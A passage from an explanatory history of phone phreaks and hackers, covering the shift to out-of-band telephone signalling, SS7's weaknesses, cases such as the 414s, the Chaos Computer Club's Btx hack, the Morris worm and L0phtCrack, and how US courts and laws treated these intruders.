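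CCIS worked only between exchanges that had computer processors. Bell could adapt some older exchanges, but others had no processor and had to wait for replacement. Bohacek, Kalro and Tomko explain in an article on the conversion plan that Bell held conversions to about 30 a year because its manufacturing capacity, installation capacity and capital were limited.

The first conversions achieved little because a trunk could use CCIS only if the exchanges at both ends had it. In a network of 100 exchanges, each with a direct route to all the others, converting ten would let fewer than 1% of the routes use the new system, and converting fifty would let about a quarter use it. Ritchie and Menard expected CCIS to cover about 80% of the trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985, nine years after the first link.

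Bell also wanted its system to work with other countries' networks. The CCITT, an international standards body, agreed in 1964 to study a replacement for its own tone-based system. In 1968 it approved the specification for No. 6, a system very similar to Bell's. Eleven telephone administrations and companies took part in field trials before the CCITT approved the final version in 1972.

CCIS soon needed a successor because, according to the technical guide *Voice Networking*, it could not adequately support a network that combined voice and data. The CCITT first defined Signalling System 7 (SS7) in 1980, and it became the standard way for telephone networks to exchange control messages. Parts of the American and Canadian networks still used the old two-tone code until the early 2000s, according to Telephone World's *Telephone Signaling System Technologies*.

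### What the fraud cost

AT&T estimated that it lost about $27 million to long-distance fraud of all kinds in 1977. That figure, which people often associate with blue boxes, also includes calls charged to stolen or invented credit card numbers and calls billed to a third person's telephone. Gum and Oxford put the provable losses from electronic devices at about $1 million a year, but say the real total might be many times greater.

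Lapsley uses a rough figure of a billion dollars for the cost of repairing the network. Provable electronic fraud would have taken a thousand years to add up to that amount. Long-distance fraud of all kinds, which came to $27 million in 1977, would have taken 37 years at that rate. That $27 million was only 0.15% of the approximately $18 billion AT&T took in from long-distance calls that year. A free call was also not necessarily a lost sale, since many phreaks would never have paid to hear the weather forecast in Tokyo.

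The case for a repair was stronger than these figures suggest because AT&T also had to consider how fast the fraud might grow. The company told Kleinfield that without its efforts to catch offenders, losses could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Its security department had an interest in believing this, but the claim was not absurd. Blue boxes had become small enough to fit in a cigarette packet, and nearly half of the 653 users AT&T had questioned in the previous few years were businessmen, who had many calls to make.

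A separate channel would not have stopped most of the fraud that AT&T could document. In late 1976, more than a hundred prisoners in New York were caught after making $100,000 of calls from the jail's pay phones. They used false credit card numbers and third-party billing, neither of which required imitating an exchange. CCIS could help by letting the network check a card number against a database, but a stolen number would pass this check. The Christian Science Monitor's *Telephone Companies Speed Up Fraud Detection* describes such a theft in the 1990s. Someone watched a man use his AT&T card at a conference in Las Vegas, and a person in Lebanon then charged $350 of calls to it in two days.

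AT&T expected CCIS to pay for itself, so it never had to decide whether to spend a billion dollars solely to stop blue boxes. Tone signalling needed equipment at both ends of every trunk, while one data link could serve hundreds of trunks. Bohacek, Kalro and Tomko predicted "a net capital savings for the Bell System". They found that converting an exchange was in many cases worthwhile even if Bell planned to replace it within two or three years. These were forecasts by the system's own planners, but they show that Bell could justify CCIS without counting any reduction in fraud.

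### Did the phreaks cause the redesign?

Barclay probably showed AT&T something new, since the company became aware of the danger in the year of his arrest. Bell Labs resumed its studies of separate signalling in the early 1960s, so he could also have influenced that work.

The famous phreaks of the 1970s came too late to influence the basic design. The CCITT approved System No. 6 three years before Rosenbaum's article made blue boxes famous and four years before YIPL printed its diagram. The publicity might have made AT&T more eager to adopt the new system, but the planners attributed the pace of installation to factory capacity and capital.

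Bell's papers mainly give reasons other than fraud for the redesign. Ritchie and Menard list four limitations of tone signalling: it was slow, could carry few kinds of signals, was prone to interference, and cost too much. They mention fraud in half a sentence, under interference. They say the incentive for a new system came in the early 1960s, when engineers realised that electronic exchanges would eventually dominate the network and would need faster signalling to reach their full potential.

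For the most common kind of long-distance call, the new signalling and electronic exchanges together would cut the time to connect from about ten seconds to one or two. If the number was busy, the exchange near the caller could play the busy tone and release the long-distance trunk at once. Bell could also route calls through parts of the country where it was not yet the busy time of day, and offer new services such as a special ring for calls from particular numbers.

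The engineers' actions after 1961 are better evidence than their list of reasons. In 1964 the CCITT standardised System No. 5 for international calls, based on a design AT&T had helped create. The system still sent its signals in-band, including a 2,600-hertz tone. Dahlbom and Ryan recall that some participants doubted whether it would be adequate for the future, but the main doubts they list concern delays and the limited range of signals, not fraud.

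Bell's choice of which exchanges to convert first also suggests that fraud was not the main reason for the redesign. In 1973 its planners wrote a computer program to pick the exchanges that would bring the most trunks into CCIS each year. They gave no extra weight to places with a lot of fraud, and New York, which had a serious problem, was not among the first six cities converted. This evidence is weaker, because connecting as many trunks as possible was also a sensible way to reduce blue-box fraud across the country.

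Bell may have understated the importance of fraud in these papers. It published them in a journal that phreaks were known to read, and it had already kept Greenstar secret for years. Internal budget documents from the early 1960s would be better evidence of its motives. But given the savings, the faster connections and the 1922 trial, Bell would very likely have moved to separate signalling without the phreaks. The phreaks may have strengthened the case for the move or brought it forward a little.

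The phreaks' influence on fraud detection is much clearer. AT&T built Greenstar and the later blue-box detectors only because people were imitating its tones. Yet detection did not end the practice. Full Disclosure argues that new technology defeated the blue box where investigation and prosecution could not. This is probably right, even though Bell adopted the technology mainly for other reasons.

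### The flaw in Signalling System 7

SS7 kept callers out of the signalling channel but relied on telephone companies not to misuse it. This was reasonable when most of them were large national operators that knew one another. Later, competition and mobile phones brought in many more companies, and some operators leased their access to outsiders. A network receiving an SS7 message often could not reliably check whether the sender had a legitimate reason to send it.

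When a mobile customer travels abroad, for example, the foreign network sends the customer's home network a message specifying where to route calls and texts. An attacker with access to SS7 can send the same kind of message about someone who has not travelled, and the home network may then deliver that person's texts to the attacker. The messages that networks use to find a phone and connect a call can also reveal roughly where its owner is.

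In 2008 Tobias Engel, a German security researcher, demonstrated this kind of tracking at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. At the 2014 congress, in December, Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl, separately showed that attackers could also use SS7 to intercept calls and texts. In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had used SS7 to redirect some customers' texts and obtain the codes that banks sent to approve transfers.

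Operators responded with firewalls that block suspicious messages, such as a report that a customer has arrived in Brazil minutes after making a call in Berlin. Like AT&T's blue-box detectors, the firewalls make the flaw harder to exploit but don't remove it. Newer mobile networks use other signalling systems, but operators have kept SS7 to serve older equipment and connect with networks that still depend on it.

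Regulators have begun to restrict access. In March 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission asked carriers what they were doing to prevent tracking through SS7 and its successor, Diameter. In April 2025 the British regulator, Ofcom, banned operators from leasing out "global titles", the addresses that networks use to exchange signalling messages. The ban applied immediately to new leases and from 22 April 2026 to most existing ones. It makes access harder to rent in Britain, but British networks still have to accept messages from foreign operators whose customers are roaming there.

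## What did hobbyists expose in early computers and software?

By about 1980 telephone exchanges were becoming computerized, and some phreaks became computer hackers. *Cyberpunk* (1995), a book about early hackers, describes how Kevin Mitnick and a friend known as Roscoe, both members of a Los Angeles phreaking gang, learned to manipulate the computers that controlled the telephone system. Other hackers had never been phreaks. They had home computers and modems, which exchange data over telephone lines, and wanted to find other computers to connect to.

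Many of them dialed into bulletin boards. A bulletin board was a computer, often in somebody's home, that answered the telephone and let callers leave messages and programs for one another. Hackers used these boards much as phreaks had used the conference call in Vancouver, except that a tip stayed on the board for the next caller to read. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), from the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, cites an estimate that Americans had about 600,000 computers at home, 120,000 to 180,000 of them with modems.

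Passwords were a weak point in four of the best-known cases of the next fifteen years, each time for a different reason.

### The 414s and the passwords nobody changed

In 1983 a group of young Milwaukee hackers, who called themselves the 414s after their area code, got into computers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York and a bank in Los Angeles. Combs (2025) interviewed one of them, Neal Patrick, for *Confessions of a teenage hacker* and puts the total at about 60 organisations. Another member, in CNN's *1980s teen computer hacker tells story*, remembers about a dozen.

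They reached these computers through Telenet, a commercial network that customers dialled into. A caller typed a number, much like a telephone number, and Telenet connected the caller to the computer with that number. The 414s tried numbers until they reached a password prompt. Then they tried the default passwords that manufacturers used to set up machines, which owners were supposed to change afterwards. A bulletin board operator who knew the group told Murphy (1984), in *Telecommunications talk*, that words such as "system" and "test" often worked.

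At Los Alamos, the 414s used a password printed in the manual of the computer's manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. They then created their own account so that they could return, and named it Joshua, after the password in *WarGames*, that summer's film about a teenage hacker. The 414s revealed how many owners had never changed the published password.

The hackers told none of the owners that they had got into their computers. At Sloan-Kettering they got into a computer that doctors across the country used to check radiation doses, and crashed it for five minutes. The crash led the centre's computer manager to look for an intruder. The centre also lost some billing records. Middleton, in *414s*, puts the damage at about $1,500 and mentions an allegation that the hackers were covering their tracks. Patrick told Combs that they may have destroyed some billing records but took no money.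 The FBI agent assigned to the case told the Associated Press (2015) that he had not known what a modem was.

Patrick, who was 17, testified before the House subcommittee in September 1983 that a computer might need more than ten years to guess a long, unknown password. He said common sense would prevent most intrusions without "million-dollar security measures". Another witness, the computer scientist Willis Ware, pointed out that most systems let callers try as many passwords as they liked, and suggested disconnecting them after three or five wrong ones.

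The case helped bring about new computer crime laws, but there is less evidence that it improved passwords. The House subcommittee concluded that employees with legitimate access were a greater threat than hackers. Its recommendations included a national commission, better training and a government "early warning" system for problems with new technology.

### A bank robbery by appointment

The Chaos Computer Club, a West German hacker group centred on Hamburg, announced its most famous break-in on national television. The target was Bildschirmtext, or Btx, an online service that the state post office, the Bundespost, had launched nationwide in 1983. Customers used a television and a telephone line to read pages, order goods and manage their bank accounts. Page providers could charge up to 9.99 marks per view, which Btx added to the viewer's bill.

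The Bundespost had plenty of warning. In *Avantgarde der Computernutzung*, a history of German hackers, Erdogan (2021) found that a participant in an early trial had worried in 1981 that "players" might crack the home banking codes. In 1984 the club showed data protection officials that it could change a Btx message after delivery. It replaced the greeting "Dear data protectors" with something ruder and changed an order for one copy of a report to an order for 1,000. According to Borchers, in *40 years ago*, the club also wrote to the Bundespost, offering to demonstrate an "electronic bank robbery by appointment only".

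That November, Wau Holland, one of the club's leading members, spoke at a data protection conference. Using a screwdriver and strips from a paper file, he showed how to open the box that held a customer's Btx identification number without breaking its seal. He could then read and change the number. Bundespost representatives were in the audience, but neither they nor the data protection officials acted on what he showed.

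Holland and another member, Steffen Wernéry, say they then used a flaw they already knew about. A Btx page could hold only 1,626 units of display information, and filling a page to that limit made the system display stray data. In that data, they said, they saw the identification number and password of a savings bank, the Hamburger Sparkasse. They logged in as the bank and had a small computer call up the club's own page all night, at 9.97 marks per call. Borchers counts 13,504 calls, or 134,634.88 marks, and Erdogan counts six more calls. Von Randow (1984) reported two weeks later that the club had gladly returned the money.

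The Bundespost at first confirmed that a fault in Btx had made the hack possible, and said it had fixed it. Three weeks later it told its employees that the fault was real but could not have revealed the password, because Btx stored passwords and identification numbers in separate areas. Btx's technical manager, Eric Danke, believes someone gave the hackers the password. A rival group of hackers in Munich said they had heard from the club that it got the password some other way. Nobody can check, because the supplier, IBM, lost the source code.

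The stunt got a bug fixed within days, after milder warnings about other weaknesses had achieved nothing. It is much less certain that the bug exposed anyone's password. If Danke is right, the club broke in with a leaked password and then presented this as a technical discovery. The two hackers had good reason to prefer their own version, because it made the Bundespost look incompetent rather than the bank careless.

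Borchers writes that the hack damaged Btx's reputation and slowed its growth for years. Erdogan finds that the number of users rose slightly afterwards, and blames the disappointing growth on high prices and an awkward remote control. Her explanation is more convincing. By 1985 Btx had about 25,000 users, although the Bundespost had planned for 400,000. France's similar Minitel service, which gave away its terminals, had about a million.

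In 1985 Lothar Portugall, a Btx user in Berlin, found a flaw in the system by copying the same page over and over. The Bundespost had promised room for several million pages, but the memory overflowed at 175,000. Five employees spent two days getting the central computer working again. The Bundespost sued Portugall and lost, because he could not have known from its own figures that this would happen.

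### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It could infect only two types of computer, both running versions of Unix, an operating system popular at universities. The next morning it infected machines at Purdue University, where Spafford was a computer scientist. His paper *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) describes in detail how the worm worked.

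One way the worm broke into computers was through finger, a program that let people look up information about a computer's users. Finger set aside 512 bytes of memory for an incoming request but did not check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra 24 overwrote neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory included the address of the next instruction to run. The new address pointed back into the request, where the worm had put instructions that gave it control of the machine.

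The worm also exploited a debugging option in sendmail, a program that delivered email. The option let testers send a message to a program instead of a person. Many suppliers and administrators left it on, so the worm could put commands where the recipient's address should have been. Like the blue box, both attacks worked because a machine treated what a user sent as an instruction.

The third weakness was passwords. Unix stored scrambled passwords in a file that any user could read. The scrambling could not be reversed, so the worm scrambled likely passwords in the same way and looked for matches. It tried each user's account name, forwards, backwards and doubled, then the user's real names, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the computer's dictionary. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Five years after the 414s, people were still choosing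 passwords that a stranger could guess. The worm also tried each password it found on the same person's accounts on other machines.

Morris had tried to limit the number of copies of his worm on each computer. When one copy detected another, one of them was supposed to shut down, but it first spent a long time guessing passwords. One copy in seven never checked for others. Copies therefore accumulated until computers became very slow or crashed. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the worm had infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, about a tenth of those on the internet. It did no permanent damage, but a few changes could have made it far more harmful.

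Nobody had received a warning about the worm. Around 3:30 the next morning a friend of Morris's at Harvard anonymously posted three brief instructions for stopping it, but the overloaded network took more than a day to deliver them, and administrators improvised in the meantime. Phil Lapsley at Berkeley, who later wrote the history of the phreaks, was one of the first to notice the worm, and a colleague of his sent out a fix for sendmail before six in the morning. That afternoon Purdue found that machines with the fix had been reinfected by another route. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over twelve hours that the fix was not enough, but had not told everyone else.

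These failures of communication led directly to a new institution. Two officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the internet's development, spent 72 hours coordinating the response. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts that one of them, William Scherlis, then proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to a letter by Lawrence Castro, a government meeting on 8 November also recommended a central place where administrators could report problems and get solutions. Six days later, DARPA's deputy director for research agreed with the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to set one up.

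DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 13 December, with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. CERT would connect the people affected with experts during an emergency and help find and repair vulnerabilities at other times. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough experts of its own for so many kinds of computer. The CERT Coordination Center later became an intermediary between people who found flaws and the companies that had to fix them.

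Of these four cases, the 1988 Internet worm is the clearest example of an outsider causing a change. The House subcommittee had asked for central leadership and an early-warning system in 1984, yet the lack of a security focal point still helped the worm spread four years later, according to GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989). CERT was created six weeks after the worm. The idea was older, and another crisis would probably have led to something similar, but it is hard to see what else would have done so in 1988.

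The worm did less to remove the weaknesses it used. Berkeley repaired finger and sendmail within two days, and audits by other programmers turned up more bugs of the same kind. But finger's flaw came from gets, a standard routine that copied input into memory without checking its length. Spafford notes that experienced programmers already knew about the danger but kept using the routine, and were about to include it in the official standard for the C programming language. The standard did not drop it until 2011.

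### How the L0pht broke Windows passwords

The L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, exposed a design flaw in Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a more secure alternative to Unix. Windows NT stored passwords as hashes, scrambled versions much like those on Unix, and checked a user by scrambling what they typed and comparing the result. Someone who copies the hashes can test guesses on their own computer as fast as it will run. Ware's rule about disconnecting callers after a few wrong passwords doesn't prevent this, because the attacker no longer has to connect to the system to test a guess.

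Windows NT kept two hashes of each password, a newer one and an older one from Microsoft's LAN Manager networking software, which earlier versions of Windows still needed. In April 1997 two members of the L0pht explained how the older scheme worked in *L0pht Advisory* (mudge and weld, 1997). The scheme changed every letter to a capital, cut or padded the password to 14 characters, split it into two halves of seven, hashed each half separately and joined the results.

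An American keyboard can produce 95 different characters, so there are 95¹⁴, or about 5 × 10²⁷, possible passwords of 14 characters. Removing lower-case letters leaves 69 characters, which alone would have made an attacker's search only about 88 times shorter. Splitting the password into two seven-character halves mattered far more. It is like a combination lock that clicks when the first half of the combination is right. If each half has 1,000 possibilities, solving them separately takes at most 2,000 tries instead of a million. For LAN Manager passwords, the attacker needed at most 2 × 69⁷ guesses, or about 1.5 × 10¹³.

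The L0pht's program, L0phtCrack, cut the work in half again by checking each guess against both halves of the password. Mudge and Weld reported that trying every combination of 39 common characters took a little over three days on an ordinary 133-megahertz Pentium PC. That is about 500,000 guesses a second, which gives the following times for one such machine.

| What the attacker searches | Guesses | Time |
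|---|---|---|
| All 14 characters together, 95 possible characters | 95¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ | About 300 trillion years |
| Two halves, one after the other, 69 possible characters | 2 × 69⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ | About 11 months |
| Both halves at once, 69 possible characters | 69⁷ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹² | Under 6 months |
| Both halves at once, 39 possible characters | 39⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ | A little over 3 days |

These times are for an exhaustive search, and one search could break every password on a network because users with the same password had the same hash. Once L0phtCrack had a password in capitals, it used the newer hash to work out which letters were lower-case. For a 14-letter password, this took at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, more guesses. The newer hash was case-sensitive and did not split the password, but this gave little protection while Windows stored the weaker hash beside it.

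An attacker still had to obtain the hashes. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison had published pwdump, which copied them from a Windows NT machine, but only for someone who already had administrator access. According to Goerzen and Coleman, Microsoft first said that this was "not a security flaw" and simply showed why customers should protect administrator accounts. That was a reasonable point about pwdump, since an administrator already controls the machine, but it did not address the criticism that the passwords were far easier to crack than customers had reason to believe. A cracked password could also give an attacker access to other systems, because people often use one password in several places.

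In July the L0pht removed most of Microsoft's defence with a new version of its password cracker. Mudge (1997), in *L0phtcrack 1.5 Lanman / NT password hash cracker*, explained that it could work from logins recorded as they crossed a network, so the attacker no longer needed an administrator's access. When someone logged in, the server sent their computer a number, called a challenge, to encrypt with keys made from the password hash. Microsoft had again split the secret into pieces that could be attacked separately. It cut the 16-byte hash into three seven-byte keys and filled the end of the last key with zeros, which left only two unknown bytes in that key. An attacker could find them in at most 65,536 attempts. Finding the other two keys still required a search through password guesses, but the guesses never had to be longer than seven characters.

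Microsoft issued two fixes. SYSKEY protected the stored hashes against tools such as pwdump. The other fix let customers stop using LAN Manager hashes for network logins, but their NT machines could then no longer work with Windows 95, which most customers also had. Mudge complained in an angry posting that month, *Windows NT rantings from the L0pht* (1997), that customers had to choose between security and being able to work. He also said that Microsoft privately agreed the scheme was terrible but blamed IBM for it, and had left the hackers' names out of its announcement. Mudge gave only one side of the quarrel, but his technical objection was sound. Like Bell, Microsoft could not simply drop an old scheme while its customers' older equipment depended on it.

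Microsoft did start talking to its critics. That summer some of its employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three hackers, including Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge. Microsoft's marketing director for NT then said that "the hackers do a service". One of the guests called the dinner a good first effort. Zatko had nearly walked out after seven minutes because he thought the Microsoft employees were there under orders and did not understand the problem.

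### Publicity as pressure

On 19 May 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified before a US Senate committee under their hacker names. They told the senators that software companies treated security as an afterthought, and that the seven of them could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. Like John Draper, who had boasted that three phreaks could jam the telephone network, they did not demonstrate their claim. But it was more plausible than it sounds, because in April 1997 a small internet provider had accidentally sent out false routing information and disrupted much of the internet for a couple of hours. The senators thanked the hackers for coming, a very different reception from the one Neal Patrick had received. The testimony made the L0pht respectable, though it is hard to link it to the repair of any particular flaw.

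Three months later another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The program's name was a pun on Microsoft's BackOffice. Anyone who got a victim to run it could then remotely control the victim's Windows 95 or 98 computer, copy files and record what the victim typed. Microsoft replied that Back Orifice did not exploit any flaw in Windows, because the victim had to install it. This was narrowly true, but the hackers were objecting to the design of Windows 95 and 98, which gave every program the user ran full control of the machine.

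The Berkman Klein Center's talk summary *Security by Spectacle* (2021) describes such sensational tools, together with work with journalists, as a way to hold companies accountable. The tools were based on the idea of full disclosure, which held that vendors would fix only the flaws everyone could see. Back Orifice is weak evidence for this idea because Microsoft could not patch the underlying problem, and in the meantime the program gave unskilled attackers a convenient tool. L0phtCrack is stronger evidence. It also gave attackers a tool, but customers could use it to test a specific claim on their own passwords, and Microsoft responded with fixes within a few months.

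### What changed Microsoft's mind

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent employees a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He told them to choose fixing security problems over adding features when they couldn't do both. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

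Goerzen and Coleman argue that years of hacker campaigns damaged Microsoft's reputation and eventually persuaded it to change. Hackers were already criticising Windows 95 on Bugtraq, a mailing list about vulnerabilities, in the year it came out. But much of this history rests on interviews with hackers, who had reason to remember their own part as decisive. Microsoft had also kept the same priorities through L0phtCrack, the Senate hearing and Back Orifice.

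The events of 2001 fit the timing much better. In July the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 computers running Microsoft's web server in a single day. It used a buffer overflow, the same kind of mistake Morris had exploited in 1988. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Gartner, a research firm whose advice large companies often follow, then recommended that businesses hit by both worms look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server.

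This threatened sales in a way that hackers' insults had not. In his memo, Gates referred to the previous year's computer viruses and the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and warned that customers would not use Microsoft's new internet services unless they could trust them. Worms and worried customers probably explain most of why Microsoft acted when it did, although a public memo might well avoid giving hackers credit.

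The hackers had more influence on what Microsoft did next. Researchers at eEye, a security company, had found the flaw that Code Red used and reported it to Microsoft, which is why a patch existed. Microsoft also needed people who knew how attackers worked, and the hacker scene that had ridiculed it was a good place to find them. It hired Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, the security firm that had acquired the L0pht. She started BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers to Microsoft to speak.

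Even so, the weakness that L0phtCrack had exposed remained in Windows after the memo. Enterprise Networking Planet's *Using Ophcrack to Crack the LM Hash Vulnerability* explains that Windows XP, released in October 2001, could still store the old LAN Manager hash beside the stronger one. Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, was the first desktop version to stop storing it by default, almost ten years after L0phtCrack.

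## How did police, courts and legislators treat phreaks and hackers?

Federal prosecutors charged phone phreaks under existing law, because a phreak who made free calls was taking a service without paying for it. The charge was wire fraud, which means using interstate communications to carry out a scheme to cheat someone. Each count carried up to five years in prison.

FBI agents and telephone company security men arrested John Draper on 8 May 1972. He was charged with sending signals "to enter the long-distance circuits to avoid lawful charges", as quoted in Fifth Estate's *Phone Phreaks Ripping Off Pa Bell* (1972). He faced seven counts, and his calls included one to a recording in Sydney that listed Australia's most popular songs. Draper pleaded no contest and received a suspended one-year sentence, a $1,000 fine and five years' probation. Although the charge was about fraud, his probation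 also barred him from telling anyone how to build a blue box.

States had their own toll-fraud laws. Section 502.7 of California's Penal Code made it a crime to avoid telephone charges by tampering with the phone company's equipment. In *People v. Mahoney*, a blue-box case from Los Angeles, prosecutors could have treated the offence as a felony if the calls were worth more than $200 in twelve months, the price of less than six hours of conversation at the mid-1950s rate from Miami to Denver.

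### A ban on printing the plans

California also made it a crime to sell "plans or instructions" for a device that avoided telephone charges. In May 1972 AT&T used this ban to get the June issue of Ramparts, a radical monthly, off the newsstands. The issue had a four-page article on building a "mute box", also called a black box. This simple device kept the exchange from registering that its owner had answered the phone, so people could call the owner long-distance for free.

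Ramparts' *How the Phone Company Interrupted Our Service* (1972) gives the magazine's account. An agent of Pacific Telephone, AT&T's company in California, visited a San Francisco distributor and left a copy of the law with the relevant words underlined. Other distributors got similar visits. The printer had already sent AT&T an advance copy of the issue. AT&T's lawyers demanded the copyright to the article, so that the company could take action against anyone who reprinted it, and the list of subscribers, so that it could watch them. Ramparts refused both demands but recalled the issue after the lawyers indicated that more than 500 wholesalers and thousands of shops could also face charges.

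AT&T never asked a court to stop Ramparts, so no judge considered whether the ban violated the constitutional right to free speech. Ramparts was angry and had lost a month's income, so its account may be biased, but newspaper reports indexed by Exploding the Phone confirm the threats and the recall. An aide to the state senator behind the 1971 version of the law told Ramparts he had drafted it as a favour to three telephone company lobbyists. According to Ramparts, half the state legislatures had passed similar laws.

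Ramparts argued that phreaks had worked out this information legally, from outside, and that anyone could lawfully publish how burglars open locks. AT&T could reasonably reply that a mute box had hardly any use except avoiding charges. But the ban also applied to people who had never made a free call, and it worked badly because subscribers already had their copies. Inside Story's *Can the phone phreaks phreak the Post Office?* (1972) describes a British pamphlet based on the article. Fifth Estate, a Detroit paper, reprinted the article in August 1974, and Michigan Bell filed charges the next month.

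### How far AT&T could listen

Most evidence against phreaks came from AT&T's own monitoring of their calls. The Communications Act of 1934 made it illegal to intercept a call and reveal what was said, so courts had to decide whether the ban applied to a telephone company protecting itself from fraud.

In November 1965 Pacific Telephone noticed that someone using Alvin Bubis's line was making unusually long calls to information operators. The next month it began recording every call on the line and continued for three months, although three days had been enough to show that he was using a blue box. Prosecutors used the recordings to convict him of sending betting information across state lines. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction in *Bubis v. United States* (1967). The judges accepted that a company could monitor a customer it reasonably suspected, but only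 as far as its investigation required.

Another appeals court allowed about three weeks of recordings in a similar case. The US Supreme Court declined to review that decision in *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969), though two justices dissented and pointed to the conflict with *Bubis*.

That summer a telephone company employee in Miami listened to Joe Engressia's calls and passed the results to the FBI, according to David Price, who obtained Engressia's FBI file and described it in CounterPunch. The FBI filed the case under espionage, although it found no threat to national security and the company thought the phreaks were only amusing themselves. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, sent warnings about Engressia to the White House, the secretary of defence and the Secret Service. Then one of Engressia's friends wrote to the FBI, quoting the Communications Act and accusing the bureau of using an illegal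 wiretap. Within days, agents wrote memos denying they had received any recordings, and the file ends there. Price believes the company waited until 1971 to have Engressia arrested because it feared exposure, which is plausible, though the file does not prove it.

Congress had changed the rules in 1968 with a wiretapping law that let telephone companies intercept calls when necessary to protect their "rights or property", but banned random monitoring except to check service quality. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Clegg* (1975) shows how companies adapted. In 1972 a former employee of Michael Clegg, a Texan businessman, told Southwestern Bell that Clegg might have a blue box. The company attached a device that printed the time and number of each call, and logged more than 200 blue-box calls in four months. To identify the caller, an investigator recorded only the ringing and greetings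 on 15 to 20 of those calls.

The court upheld Clegg's conviction on 13 counts of wire fraud. It accepted the four months of monitoring because an earlier arrest might have alerted other people in a nationwide investigation. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Freeman* (1975) likewise treated the companies' power to listen as limited. Under these rulings, AT&T could monitor calls to help prosecute fraud, but it needed some reason to suspect a particular customer. Greenstar, AT&T's secret surveillance system, had monitored millions of calls without such a reason.

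### WarGames and a new federal crime

The 414s had not stolen telephone service, and in 1983 no federal law dealt specifically with breaking into a computer. Two of them pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls, a charge that poorly described their break-in at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Before Neal Patrick testified to the House subcommittee, its chairman showed a few minutes of *WarGames*. A House report on the bill that became the 1984 law described the film's automatic dialling as realistic.

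Congress might well have passed a computer crime law without the film or the 414s. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had proposed one in 1977, and banks and card companies were worried about electronic fraud. But the film and the 414s gave legislators a threat that voters could picture, and the law passed about a year after the hearing.

The 1984 law covered only unauthorised access to national security secrets, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) added fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords, and extended the law to crimes that involved computers in more than one state. Since 1996 it has applied to any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every computer on the internet.

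### What counts as authorization

Most offences under the CFAA depend on whether someone accessed a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress never defined the first phrase, but it defined the second as using permitted access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Some cases are easy. A stranger who guesses a password has no authorization, and a clerk who opens payroll files closed to her account exceeds hers.

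Other cases are much harder. Suppose a bank's website shows a customer her statement at a web address that ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's statement. If authorization depends on technical barriers, she has probably committed no crime, because the bank put up no barrier. If it depends on the owner's rules, she may have committed one by breaking terms of service she never read. If it depends on what the owner meant the page to do, she may be guilty even if no rule mentions web addresses. A security researcher would try the same thing without knowing beforehand which test a court would use.

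Robert Tappan Morris's appeal over his 1988 worm depended partly on this question. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization on a network he was allowed to use. In United States v. Morris (1991), the appeals court disagreed because he had not used sendmail and finger for their intended functions. It also ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to get into the computers, not that he intended to cause damage. This mattered because Morris had tried, clumsily, to limit the worm's spread. The trial court had already sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

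Prosecutors later tried broader interpretations of the law. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, of misdemeanours for using a false profile on the social network MySpace to torment a teenager, who killed herself. The profile had broken MySpace's terms of service. The judge threw out the verdict because treating such a breach as a crime would turn a great many internet users into criminals without fair warning.

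Andrew Auernheimer's case was much closer to the bank example. In 2010 he and a friend collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's website, which gave out an address to anyone who supplied a valid device number. A jury convicted him, and he went to prison. In 2014 an appeals court released him because the government had tried him in the wrong state, so the judges did not have to decide whether querying a public website in this way was a crime.

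### The raids of 1990

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network partly failed for about nine hours. A mistake in AT&T's software caused the failure, but some investigators suspected hackers, and nine days later the Secret Service searched the homes of several young hackers in New York. In May, about 150 agents took part in Operation Sundevil, a nationwide series of raids aimed mainly at people who traded stolen credit card numbers and telephone codes. The agents seized about 40 computers and 23,000 disks but made only a few arrests.

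The best-known prosecution of that year was of Craig Neidorf, a student in Missouri who edited the online hacker magazine Phrack. He had published a shortened version of an administrative document about the 911 emergency telephone system, which a hacker had copied from a computer at BellSouth, a regional telephone company. Prosecutors charged Neidorf with wire fraud and transporting stolen property. BellSouth valued the document at $79,449, a figure that included the full price of the computer on which an employee had written it.

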